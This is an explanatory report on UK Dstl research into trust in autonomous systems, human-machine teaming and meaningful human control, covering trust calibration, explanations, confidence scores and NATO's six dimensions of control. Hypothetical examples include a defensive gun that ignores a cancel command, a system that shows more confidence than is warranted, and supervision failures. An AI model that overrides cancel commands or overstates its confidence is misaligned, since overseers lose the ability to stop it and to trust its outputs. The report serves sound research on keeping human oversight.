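# Dstl's research on trust in autonomous systems and human-machine teaming

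## What is Dstl, and what does it mean by trust, autonomy and human-machine teaming?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is part of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It carries out and commissions research for the armed forces and other parts of government concerned with security, on subjects from nerve agents to satellites. Some of this research is about when people rely on autonomous or AI-enabled systems, how they keep control of them, and how a person and a machine can share a job such as analysing intelligence or running a command post. This work is largely in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment, and how to design equipment to suit them.

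The government created Dstl in July 2001, when it split up and part-privatised the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. Dstl is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which means it is part of the ministry but has its own management. According to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, which Dstl produced for its 25th anniversary in June 2026, it employs around 4,800 staff, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, and has its main sites at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. Its customers include the police as well as the armed forces, and in 2018 it took over the Home Office's technology centre. Until 2017 it was also a trading fund, funded by charging its customers. Its funding has since come under the defence budget, according to its annual report (Dstl, 2025). Under Dstl's framework document (Dstl, 2025), the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser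 commissions the defence research portfolio, so Dstl's researchers mostly work on questions that the ministry has decided to fund.

### After the 2025 defence review

The Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 plan for the armed forces, put Dstl's future in some doubt by proposing a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation. In *Defence: Research*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Maria Eagle (2025) said the new body would come about "by an evolution of Dstl" and of the MOD's science and technology staff. Two months later another minister, Luke Pollard (2025), said in *Defence: Innovation and Research* that the MOD had not yet decided what form the organisation would take, that it might keep the Dstl brand, and that Dstl's status as an arm's-length body was under review. By then Dstl had joined the National Armaments Director Group, which now brings together the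 MOD's research, procurement and support, and Dstl's chief executive reported to the group's director.

The reorganisation has so far not changed Dstl's name or legal form. In April 2026, *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (Pollard, 2026) announced which defence bodies had closed or changed category, and Dstl was not among them. In May, Dstl's home page still described it as an executive agency. The latest change came on 28 October 2026, when the MOD appointed Anthony Reeves as Director General Innovation. He leads an area that combines teams from Dstl with three other organisations, including UK Defence Innovation, the MOD's body for bringing in new technology. The MOD says this area has about 4,800 experts and scientists, according to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area*. Dstl gave the same number for its own staff alone in June, so either a substantial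 part of Dstl stays outside the new area or one of the figures is imprecise.

The successor organisation's role is less settled than its name. Eagle wanted it to concentrate on work that has to happen inside government, such as early-stage research that officials must lead, chemical and biological defence, explosives, counter-terrorism technology, and keeping the MOD an "intelligent customer" that knows enough to judge what suppliers offer. Human factors and autonomy are not on that list, but they could fit under the last item, which could include finding out whether operators have good reason to rely on a supplier's drone.

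### Robots, drones and their operators

Dstl's fullest public description of its work on autonomy is its guidance page *Robotics and autonomous systems*, last updated in June 2022. The page is slightly out of date. For example, it directs small companies to the Defence and Security Accelerator, which UK Defence Innovation absorbed in July 2025, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025).

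Dstl's trials show why an engineering laboratory needs psychologists. During the Army Warfighting Experiment of 2020, soldiers, aircrew and Dstl scientists spent two weeks on Salisbury Plain with uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles from industry. Helicopter pilots controlled the uncrewed aircraft from their cockpits, while tank commanders and troops on foot used the machines to find targets in built-up areas. In another demonstration, a very small number of operators controlled a swarm of more than 20 drones, which carried out different tasks at the same time. Taking on a second aircraft, or twenty, changes a pilot's or operator's job and may make them worse at their original work. Dstl presents these trials as successes of the technology and gives no figures for how much people noticed, how often they stepped in, or whether they relied on the machines at the right moments.

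The same page lists five capability areas: design, integration and interfaces; "consent, trust and confidence"; verification, validation and vulnerabilities; human-machine teaming; and threat assessment. Dstl describes the "consent, trust and confidence" area as "assured autonomous systems that match our ethics and are not inadvertently harmful". That description covers only properties of the machine, not whether a soldier trusts it, and much of the research on the subject depends on distinguishing the two.

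### The basic terms

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. In a car, for example, trust is the driver's belief in the fuel gauge, and trustworthiness is the gauge's accuracy. One driver might believe a broken gauge and run out of fuel on the motorway, while another might doubt a working one and stop for petrol every thirty miles. Repairing the gauge would help only the first driver, and reassuring that driver without repairing it would make things worse. Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's reliance on a system rises and falls with its actual reliability in the situation at hand.

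Dstl's *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) defines a system as having autonomy if it uses AI to make its own decisions and so determines its own course of action. Dstl applies this wide definition to both email spam filters and self-driving cars, though it admits that the boundary is not strict. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes autonomy from automation more sharply. Unlike an automated system, an autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. An operator can in principle learn the rules of an automated machine, but has to rely partly on experience of how an autonomous one has behaved so far.

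The 2021 text does not make clear how far experience with an autonomous system helps a supervisor predict its behaviour. Dstl warns early on that the behaviour of autonomous systems "can sometimes be unpredictable", and later describes them as "much more predictable than humans". Both could be true if the systems behave steadily in familiar conditions and oddly in unfamiliar ones. But that would be awkward for a supervisor, who would have to rely on expectations formed in familiar conditions when the conditions were unfamiliar.

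Human-machine teaming means dividing and coordinating work between people and machines so that each does what it is good at. In the 2020 text, Dstl calls it human-autonomy teaming and asks how a system can work with its operator as part of a team instead of as another tool. The word "team" is figurative, since the machine has no stake in the result, but the arrangement still requires someone to decide who does what, a person who knows what the machine is doing, and a way to hand work back and forth.

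People in the field also describe the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until that person decides, as when a satnav suggests a turn and the driver chooses whether to take it. A person on the loop watches the machine run and can step in, like a driver with a foot near the brake while cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. This is also called supervisory control. With the person out of the loop, the machine acts alone, as an airbag does when it fires before anyone could decide whether it should. The airbag contains no AI, so the amount of autonomy in a machine and the amount of human involvement are separate scales. Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person can affect the outcome, which is one reason why the MOD has a separate policy on human involvement.

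### What the two biscuit books ask of a system

The 2020 and 2021 texts are "biscuit books", Dstl's name for short, non-technical guides that a reader can read over a cup of tea. Dstl writes them for the people it works with in the MOD and elsewhere. Another, from 2023, covers intelligence analysis.

The 2020 book breaks an AI project into nine "building blocks". Four make up the system itself (data, algorithms, platform, integration), three determine whether it succeeds (advantage, consent, confidence), and two support the rest (enterprise, expertise). Under each block, Dstl lists questions for the project team to answer. Those about users are mostly under integration. Dstl asks whether it is clear to operators how to get the result they want, how they keep meaningful control "where necessary", whether autonomy in one role could make it harder for the same person to perform another, and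 whether the user will get bored. If the machine does most of the work and leaves only the tedious parts, the user's attention drifts and the performance of the whole system can fall. Dstl also asks that the user keep a worthwhile role rather than spend the day correcting the machine's work.

Under "confidence", Dstl asks who needs to trust the system, what they need to understand, and what the project must provide "to obtain this trust". It notes that the answers differ for direct users, people who make decisions based on the system's outputs, regulators and the public. A commander who sees only a summary on a screen needs different evidence from the operator who watches the machine make mistakes. Dstl frames trust as something a project has too little of, and doesn't ask about users who trust the system too much. It comes closest to addressing this when it advises letting people gain experience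 by experimenting with a system before they use it live.

The 2021 book covers assurance, which, as Dstl defines it, makes "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". Developers gather evidence about how they built the system and how the finished product behaves, then arrange it in a structured argument called the assurance case. They should also look for negative evidence, and in Dstl's view a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with risk, which depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and with exposure, which depends on how many copies of the system are in use and for how long. With too little assurance, an organisation may field an unsafe system, or hold back a good one and lose the benefit.

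Dstl wants confidence that a system's safety does not depend on "superhuman efforts" from its operators, and says it is both unfair and unsafe to expect them to react instantly in a confusing situation. If a developer's safety case assumes that the operator will intervene, that claim needs evidence from tests with people. Dstl adds that when an autonomous system causes harm its overseer never intended, moral and legal responsibility becomes harder to trace. As a partial engineering solution, it suggests a simple, conventional monitor that can catch a failed output and bring the system to a safe stop, so that safety depends less on the AI component. This would also reduce reliance on the operator's reflexes.

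Neither book reports an experiment. Dstl says the 2020 book is based on the accumulated experience of its research teams, so it is good evidence of what practitioners have seen go wrong but weak evidence of how often it happens or which remedy works. Dstl states outright that nobody yet knows how much assurance is enough for a given risk.

### Who does the research, and who can read it

Dstl's own scientists do some of this work, and Dstl pays companies and universities to do a good deal more. Its scientists also take part in NATO research groups, where allied governments pool studies.

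One example of Dstl's work with academics is a one-day workshop held at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 1 October 2019. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton led it, and academics from Southampton, University College London and Nottingham organised it with Dstl's AI Lab, its centre for AI and data science, according to the University of Southampton's *Responsible Human-Machine Teaming Workshop*. It covered responsible and explainable AI, human-centred design, and the interaction of people with robots. The advance notice, the University of Southampton's *Responsible Human-Machine Teaming Event* (2019), gave civilian examples such as driverless cars and disaster relief. Its premise was that in such teams "neither humans nor machines may always be in control". Two years later, Dstl's robotics page promised that humans would always have "overarching meaningful control of any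 AI system". The two statements are consistent only if humans can keep overarching control while a machine is temporarily in charge. The organisers were free to start from their premise because the event did not represent the MOD's position, and its agenda does not show what Dstl itself concluded. Dstl ran a similar event on automation with the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in the UK. The report on that event, the University of Liverpool's *Automation of future roles*, includes trust in automated systems among its priority areas.

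Similar caution applies to Dstl's own publications. Its papers and guides carry disclaimers, such as the typical one in the 2020 biscuit book, under which the text offers advice and "does not represent departmental or government policy". Recommendations in Dstl papers are therefore not binding, and readers cannot infer from them what the MOD requires of a system in service, because the MOD sets those requirements in its own documents. The disclaimer has no bearing on whether the science is sound.

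Dstl says that most of the research it releases appears in open-access, peer-reviewed publications, and it keeps a public list. Of the roughly seventy titles it highlighted for 2026, three deal directly with trust in AI or autonomy: one on whether current cognitive models can support experts in adopting AI, one on operators' trust in uncrewed aircraft, and one on human reliance on AI in decision making. Much of the rest is about biology and chemistry.

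Dstl runs a repository named Athena for research reports sponsored by the MOD, and it holds more than the public list does. People in government, industry and universities who belong to the defence and security community can ask for a full text, but release depends on the report's classification and conditions, according to Dstl's *Access defence science and technology research* (2024). *Defence Research Report Specification* (Nathan, 2024) requires both Dstl staff and contractors to send their reports to Athena. It also describes the markings that can restrict them, from security classifications and "UK Eyes Only" to an instruction not to share a document outside the MOD. Ownership can also restrict a report, because under some contracts the company keeps the rights. References can be hard to follow too, because an author who cites a report whose title is too sensitive to disclose gives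 only its number, author and date.

These rules probably bias the public record as well as shrinking it. A laboratory study with volunteers and an invented task is easy to publish. An adversary could use the results of a trial showing how often trained operators misjudged a particular weapon or sensor, so that kind of report is the most likely to stay in Athena. A reader who finds no published study of trust in a system now in service cannot tell whether the results are restricted or nobody ran a trial.

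## What makes people trust an autonomous system, and can their trust be made to match its reliability?

In an invented example, a drone operator has to decide whether objects on the ground are military vehicles, and a detector gives its own answer for each image. Half the images are clear and half are foggy. The detector is right on 95% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones, while the operator working alone is right on 80% of each.

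| What the operator does | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the detector's answer | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never accepts it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts it only in clear weather | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Accepts it only in fog | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Accepting the detector's answers in fog is over-trust, and it lowers accuracy on the foggy images by 20 points. Ignoring them in clear weather is under-trust, and it lowers accuracy on the clear images by 15 points. An operator with calibrated trust would accept them only in clear weather. This requires knowing how the detector's accuracy varies with the weather, because an operator who knew only its average score of 77.5% would sensibly ignore it and never reach 87.5%. John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 paper gave the field its first conceptual model of appropriate trust, used a separate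 term, "resolution", for how finely trust follows differences in capability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of calibration back to work on decision aids in the 1980s.

The operators in the last two rows of the table both accept half of the detector's answers, but one scores 87.5% and the other 70%. Experimenters therefore cannot tell whether people rely on a machine well just by counting how often they rely on it.

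### Trust before anyone has used the system

People often form an opinion of a system before they have any experience of it. In 2018 Fiona Butcher of Dstl proposed a model of this early stage, the Initial Trust in AI Model, based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour. The theory holds that people mostly do what they intend to do, and that their intentions depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. For example, people are more likely to cycle to work if they like cycling, their colleagues approve, and they own a bicycle.

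In Butcher's version, the act is trusting an AI system, and the three factors are prior attitudes, organisational norms and perceived control over the decision to trust. An officer's initial trust would then depend on what the officer already thinks of AI, whether the unit expects people to use it, and whether the officer feels free to say no. Control is harder to apply in a military setting, because an officer ordered to use a tool has little say over using it but can still privately disbelieve it. In that case, the officer's reliance on the tool is weak evidence of trust. The emphasis on norms addresses a gap in the field. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found too little research on how organisational and social factors shape trust.

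Butcher planned to test the model with a randomised online comparison. Participants would come from the Advanced Command and Staff Course, which prepares mid-career officers for senior posts and has an intake of 300. All would read about a fictional AI recruitment tool, but only some would see a description that praised its reputation. Butcher would then measure how much they intended to trust the tool. If the model is right, intended trust should be higher among officers who read the praise, and among those with favourable attitudes, supportive colleagues and a sense of choice.

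Random allocation is a strength, since any sizeable difference between the groups should come from the praise. The sample size is more of a limitation. If every officer on the course took part, each group would have 150 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If only half took part, the difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be detected as reliably.

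The 2018 paper presents the plan and reports no results. Results may appear in Butcher's later University of Leicester thesis on the same subject, *Psycho-social factors influencing trust in artificial intelligence advice systems* (2022).

Whatever its results, the experiment can show only what officers say they would do with a tool that does not exist. The review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, and the experiment measures only trust. A later study, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), also measures attitudes rather than use. It examines US military views on AI in strategic decisions with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to see which ones change people's answers.

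The bigger difficulty is that the praise changes what officers think of the tool without changing the tool, so a positive result would show how to produce over-trust as much as justified trust. In the invented example, very positive reports about the detector might persuade an operator who never accepts its answers to accept them all, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 77.5%. Reputation can be good evidence, for example when other units have used a tool for years and checked its results. An experiment could distinguish justified trust from over-trust by giving some participants a good tool and others a poor one, praising each tool to half of its users, and then letting everyone work with the tool they were given.

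### What was known about the armed forces in 2021

In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review published by King's College London, Krause (2021) described trust among military users as considerably under-researched. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and a University of Southampton programme supported the review, which is not Dstl work and draws mostly on government and think-tank documents.

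The one notable exception Krause found was a 2020 survey of Australian officer cadets by Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt. The cadets rated the importance of 13 considerations on a five-point scale. Worries about safety and accurate targeting lowered their trust, while lower running costs, which senior officials often cite in favour of autonomous systems, seemed to matter little. However, cadets are future users, and few are likely to have experienced the failure of an autonomous system during an operation.

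Krause also summarised a 2018 MOD concept note on human-machine teaming. The MOD hoped to build trust through technology, predictability, familiarity and context, and assumed that personnel would trust a system more if they understood its technology better. That holds for a good system, but an operator who learns that a detector's training images contained no fog should trust it less in fog. The MOD came closer to matching trust to reliability under "context", where it accepted that weather and the state of the battlefield affect how much trust a system deserves.

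Public trust in defence AI carries similar risks. Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, including Sarah Knight of Dstl, warn that excessive public fear of the technology could lead to restrictive regulation that delays useful systems. They also consider public over-trust a danger.

### Calibrating trust quickly in a coalition

People ordinarily calibrate their trust in a machine by using it long enough to learn where it goes wrong. Dstl took part in research on what to do when there is no time for this, through Distributed Analytics and Information Science (DAIS), a US-UK alliance that studied military coalitions. The US Army Research Laboratory and the MOD funded the work, according to the acknowledgements of *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (2020).

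Gavin Pearson of Dstl was part of the alliance team that wrote *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes an analyst who has to use another country's software on a network that keeps dropping out. The available software changes with the analyst's location and the state of the network. It learned from data gathered in earlier operations, the enemy may be feeding it false data, and nobody has time to label enough new examples to retrain it. The analyst therefore cannot learn the software's "error boundary", the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong, and has to judge each output as it arrives. Tomsett and colleagues call this rapid trust calibration, and propose that the software should help by supplying explanations and statements of its uncertainty.

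An explanation shows what the software based its answer on. In one example, a classifier labels an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so discounts the answer. The explanation helps only because the analyst knows something that the training data did not reflect. A newcomer without that knowledge might find the same explanation reassuring.

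Uncertainty is harder to convey because it comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is unpredictability in the thing itself, such as the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A classifier might give a 50% chance to each of two vehicle types because it has learned from many similar images and the types look alike from that angle, or because it has never processed anything like the image. The analyst can't tell which from the 50% figure alone. In the first case another similar photograph will not help, and in the second the analyst should disregard the classifier.

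Tomsett and colleagues consider evidential learning a promising technique. It separates the two kinds of uncertainty by producing a spread of possible probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution) instead of a single figure. The spread depends on one number per class, which represents the amount of evidence for that class. With two classes, the values 100 and 100 give a narrow spread around 50%, while 1 and 1 also average 50% but make every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely.

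The camouflage example shows why they want both aids together. If the enemy introduces a new pattern, the classifier may still produce an explanation, but a meaningless one, because the image is unlike anything in its training data. The analyst would see high epistemic uncertainty and know to ignore both the answer and the explanation.

Tomsett and colleagues did not test any of this on people. Their paper is a Perspective, an argued proposal, and they call their scenario "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". They acknowledge that some methods of explaining a neural network after the fact fail basic sanity checks, that it is unclear how to verify an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and that people are poor at reasoning with probabilities. Users are also prone to automation bias, where they accept a computer's output in place of their own judgement, and to algorithm aversion, where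 they drop an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes that they would forgive in a person. Explanations might make automation bias worse, since some earlier studies found that they led people to trust decision aids too much.

### Do explanations and confidence scores work?

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of explanations. It shares two authors, Dave Braines and Alun Preece, with the earlier work, but IBM and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it, not Dstl. The study used "concept bottleneck" models, which first detect features that people can name and then work out an answer from them. A user can look at the features, change any that seem wrong, and watch the answer update.

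Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions, on which the model was right 70% of the time. When they left the model's features unchanged, they agreed with it on 82% of images; when they changed some, they agreed with its original answer on only 66%. Furby and colleagues conclude that the doctors who made no changes over-trusted the model and that making changes helped to calibrate trust. That seems too strong, because the doctors chose when to make changes and probably did so when they already doubted the answer, which could explain the lower agreement. They could also have agreed with the model because they had reached the same diagnosis themselves. Their accuracy was about 78% whether or not they made changes.

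In the larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model chose the best move on 98.9% of test hands, and a weaker version chose it on 81.3%.

| Players' choice of the best move | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with no explanation | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice with the detected features shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |

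Showing players the features gave a statistically significant improvement, though only just (p = 0.042), while letting players change them did not. Players who made changes agreed with the model more often, but the data do not show that they played better, and Furby and colleagues warn of over-trust. For the stronger model, under-trust looks like the larger problem, since even the best group scored about eight points below what the model scored alone on its test hands. Some players may have preferred their own strategies.

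The most important result for the DAIS proposal is that when people corrected the list of features, the list usually became more accurate but the model's final answer mostly did not. This was apparently because the model weighted the features differently than people do. An analyst could therefore understand what a classifier had detected in an image and still be wrong about when to believe its answer.

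Other recent work suggests that the content of an explanation matters a great deal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI system, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the machine's by 12%. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a more interpretable model made people overconfident, and another in which explanations helped because they showed where and why the system might fail. A warning that the detector is weak in fog is this second kind of explanation.

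Confidence scores also have a mixed record. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the joint decisions. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. A confidence score can improve joint decisions only if the person and the machine are weak in different situations. If the drone operator were also only 60% accurate in fog, knowing when to distrust the detector would not help, because the operator would have no better answer to use instead.

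The same paper cites an experiment in which people became more accurate when a model displayed more confidence than was justified, presumably because they had been ignoring good advice. Building this exaggeration into a military system would be risky, since the system would also display too much confidence in the fog.

In a 2008 defence study of a combat identification aid, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, participants who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and used it more than those who did not. Someone has to measure that reliability first, and keep measuring it as conditions change. *Principles into Practice*, an ethics tool made in collaboration with Dstl, links trust to the MOD's requirement to assess AI systems continuously throughout their lives.

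Software could also take over part of the calibration. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator that learns from past cases whether to trust the person or the AI in the current one. The evaluation used records from earlier studies, including one of endoscopists, rather than teams making live decisions. The indicator may sometimes mark every available opinion as untrustworthy, which may be accurate but leaves the team without an answer.

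### Trusting a medic who thinks alike

Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a study of another possible source of trust, shared priorities. In October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton, Dstl and the US defence research agency DARPA studied whether military medics would delegate triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first. The researchers used desktop exercises and then virtual reality to record each medic's priorities, such as whether to treat a victim before an injured attacker, or to favour a casualty from a similar military background. An AI system then reproduced the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them, and the participant decided whether to delegate to that "medic". Participants learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

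Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results. The design improves on Butcher's in one respect, because the medics reviewed actual decisions before they chose. But because of the concealment, the trial measures trust in an apparent colleague, and people who would delegate to a like-minded medic might refuse a like-minded machine. The scenarios also deliberately had no correct answer, so accuracy cannot show whether a medic's trust was well placed. Shared priorities are a sensible reason to delegate a question of values, but a medic who takes them as evidence that the system can recognise internal bleeding is over-trusting it.

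Delegation is also only one of the things a person can do when unsure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that research on calibration overlooks this. It uses Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's list of strategies for deciding how to decide, which also includes following rules and routines or taking small steps that can be reversed. Whether to trust an adviser concerns only delegation, yet most studies treat it as the whole decision. The invented example has the same fault, since the operator can only accept the detector's answer or give their own. A real operator might send the drone lower for a second look. If that made the operator right on 95% of the foggy images, the overall score would be 95%, above the 87.5% that comes from knowing exactly when to trust the detector.

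## How can people keep meaningful control of an AI-enabled system?

An operator who distrusts a drone's detector in fog can send the drone lower for a second look only if there is time and the drone accepts the order. Calibrated trust is therefore not the same as control, because an operator can correctly judge that a system is wrong and still be unable to change what it does.

Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Dstl say that people have control of an AI-based system when they can influence it through "timely, informed choices" to get the best possible operational outcome. By this definition, an operator has no control if they press the stop button too late, press it at random, or press one that isn't connected to anything. The paper, *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems*, probably dates from 2019, the year other researchers cite and the year of the NATO workshop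 whose proceedings contain it, although Boardman's own later work lists it as 2017.

Boardman and Butcher distinguish meaningful control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which serves performance. The two usually go together, but they can conflict. If a person must approve every shot, a ship's defences may meet legal requirements but respond too slowly to stop a missile. A faster system might stop the missile but leave nobody able to check that the target was not an airliner.

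### The six dimensions

A NATO exploratory team broke control down into six dimensions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), by Boardman and David McNeish, who is also at Dstl, starts from these dimensions. The table applies them to a hypothetical gun that defends a base against drones and picks its own targets.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the gun's operator could lack it |
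|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the person | The operator can fire or hold, but jamming the drone is not on the menu |
| Ability to affect behaviour | What the person can change, either live or by setting limits beforehand | The gun ignores a cancel command once it has locked on |
| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | The gun fires while the operator is still reading the alert |
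| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the person's picture of events is | The operator does not know that a friendly helicopter is due |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the person knows its state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its recommendations | The operator does not know that one radar has failed |
| Ability to predict | Whether the person can foresee what the system will do in different conditions | The operator does not expect the gun to mistake a flock of birds for drones |

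Each dimension is a matter of degree and can change during a mission. Boardman and McNeish give no rule for combining them. Adding up scores would be a mistake, because an operator who understood the gun perfectly but had no time to stop it would score well on most dimensions and still have no control over the shot.

A person who is formally in charge but cannot in practice affect the outcome has only nominal control. Suppose an analyst has to approve or reject 300 proposed targets in an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, the analyst can check only 30 and has to decide on the other 270 without one. Governments have discussed this risk in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. An organisation may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for a failure they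 could not prevent, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

### From dimensions to requirements

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, has objected that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to use in policy or law and lacks a unifying theory. Several governments have made the same complaint. Alternative terms such as "appropriate judgment", "sufficient supervision" and "substantive involvement" have not helped much, because there is no international agreement on how they differ.

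The NATO research group HFM-330, whose members came from seven countries and included Boardman, tried to make the idea testable by drafting example system requirements for each dimension, which Boardman and McNeish set out. An engineering requirement must be precise enough to test, so the examples have placeholders in square brackets that each project must replace with its own measurable value. The requirement for time is that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict its behaviour, make a decision and carry it out.

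Suppose that the gun fires 20 seconds after it alerts the operator, unless the operator cancels. Suppose also that in tests, operators take on average 8 seconds to understand the situation, 4 to check the state of the gun, 3 to work out what it will do next, 5 to decide and 3 to enter the command. That totals 23 seconds, so the gun fires 3 seconds before a typical operator could stop it and fails the requirement. A careless project team could hide this failure by filling in the blank with "20 seconds", the time the gun allows. The value needs to come from tests with people, and even the average of 23 is too low, because about half the operators will need longer. If 95% of them finish within 30 seconds, 30 would be a more sensible value.

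One remedy is to alert the operator earlier. A longer-range radar might give them 35 seconds, which is enough for nearly everyone. But a distant object is harder to identify, so the operator may understand the situation less well despite having more time. Another option is to make the gun wait for approval. During the 23-second delay, a drone flying at 40 metres per second would get 920 metres closer to the base.

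The commander could also set limits in advance, so that the gun may fire only within two kilometres of the base, only for the next hour, and only at small objects flying towards it. With these limits on place, time and behaviour, people don't have to make a decision in 20 seconds, but they do have to foresee an hour of events, including a helicopter arriving early because it is low on fuel. HFM-330's draft allows for this by requiring the system to give people the information they need to understand the likely future situation in which it will act without supervision.

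Much of Kwik's objection still applies because the draft requirements contain blanks. The blanks are reasonable, since a mine-clearing robot and a missile defence system need different values, and Boardman and McNeish say that each project must do its own analysis. Time is also fairly easy to measure. A project could test understanding by pausing an exercise and asking the operator ten questions about it, though someone would still have to decide how many right answers are enough. The requirement for freedom of choice is the weakest, because it asks only for "[sufficient freedom of choice]". A tester can count the options on a menu, but the count does not show whether they include the one the operator needs. The drafts would usefully make a project state its standard openly, but they would not stop it from choosing one that its system already meets.

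### When supervision fails

Tsamados and Taddeo critically reviewed research on human control of AI and found that supervisory control, with a person on the loop, is the dominant approach to controlling AI in use. Boardman and McNeish give several reasons why it may not work. An enemy or bad weather may cut communications. The system may have to respond faster than a person can, as in defence against an incoming missile. There may also be too many systems for one person to watch, or too much information for anyone to understand.

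One operator can be unable to control several systems at once, even when each system passes its own test. Suppose one person supervises two of the improved guns, each of which allows the operator 35 seconds, and both raise an alert at the same moment. If each alert takes 23 seconds to handle, the operator finishes the second after 46 seconds, which is 11 seconds too late. Boardman and McNeish identify this as an unsolved problem and add that systems may also affect each other in unforeseen ways. Testing the guns together would reveal the clash of alerts, but a larger network has too many combinations of systems and events to test them all.

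Tsamados and Taddeo argue that foundation models make the supervisory approach even harder to apply. These are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A supervisor can see a drone turn the wrong way, but if a foundation model summarises forty intelligence reports and leaves out the one that matters, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to step in. The range of tasks also makes it hard to learn where the model fails, and so to understand it and predict what it will do.

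### Spreading control across the system's life

Boardman and McNeish conclude that people need to build control into every stage of a system's life instead of leaving it to the operator. They describe HFM-330's version of the lifecycle, in which politicians, officials and military leaders first set law, policy and doctrine. Designers then decide how to divide functions between person and machine, and what the controls can do. Testers check whether human involvement suits the full range of intended uses. Trainers teach operators and commanders the system's limits, and planners set bounds for each mission. During the mission, people monitor the system, intervene where they can, or rely on the bounds the planners set. In the debrief, they ask whether the system behaved as intended and report any loss of control, and what they learn goes back into design and training.

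In the gun case, a designer could add the missing cancel command, a tester could discover the 3-second shortfall, and a planner could keep the helicopter's route out of the firing zone. The operator can do none of this once the alert has sounded. The philosopher Steven Umbrello considers control over design more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can step in will understand why the system is misbehaving.

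The weakness of the lifecycle approach is that people are involved at some point in the life of almost any weapon. People design, test and lay a landmine, but they can't stop it from going off decades later when a civilian steps on it. Early decisions can make later control possible, or set limits tight enough to replace it, but they don't count as control merely because a person made them. Spreading control over many people can also make it harder to say who is to blame. Boardman and McNeish partly address this by asking for clear lines of accountability and a record of who is responsible for the AI's effects.

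They also say that control must be reassessed quickly during an operation, when the enemy, the command structure or the system itself may change. They call this challenging but necessary, and do not propose a method. If the base's gun moved to a busy port, the team there would have to repeat the tests with new operators and traffic, perhaps within days.

### What HFM-330 finally published

The group's final report was still a draft when Boardman and McNeish wrote. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. It classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by whom (one person or several), and by whether it is direct or indirect. The six dimensions describe what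 a person needs to have any of these kinds of control. For instance, the commander's limits on the gun are control exercised beforehand, and they work only if the commander can predict what will happen in the coming hour.

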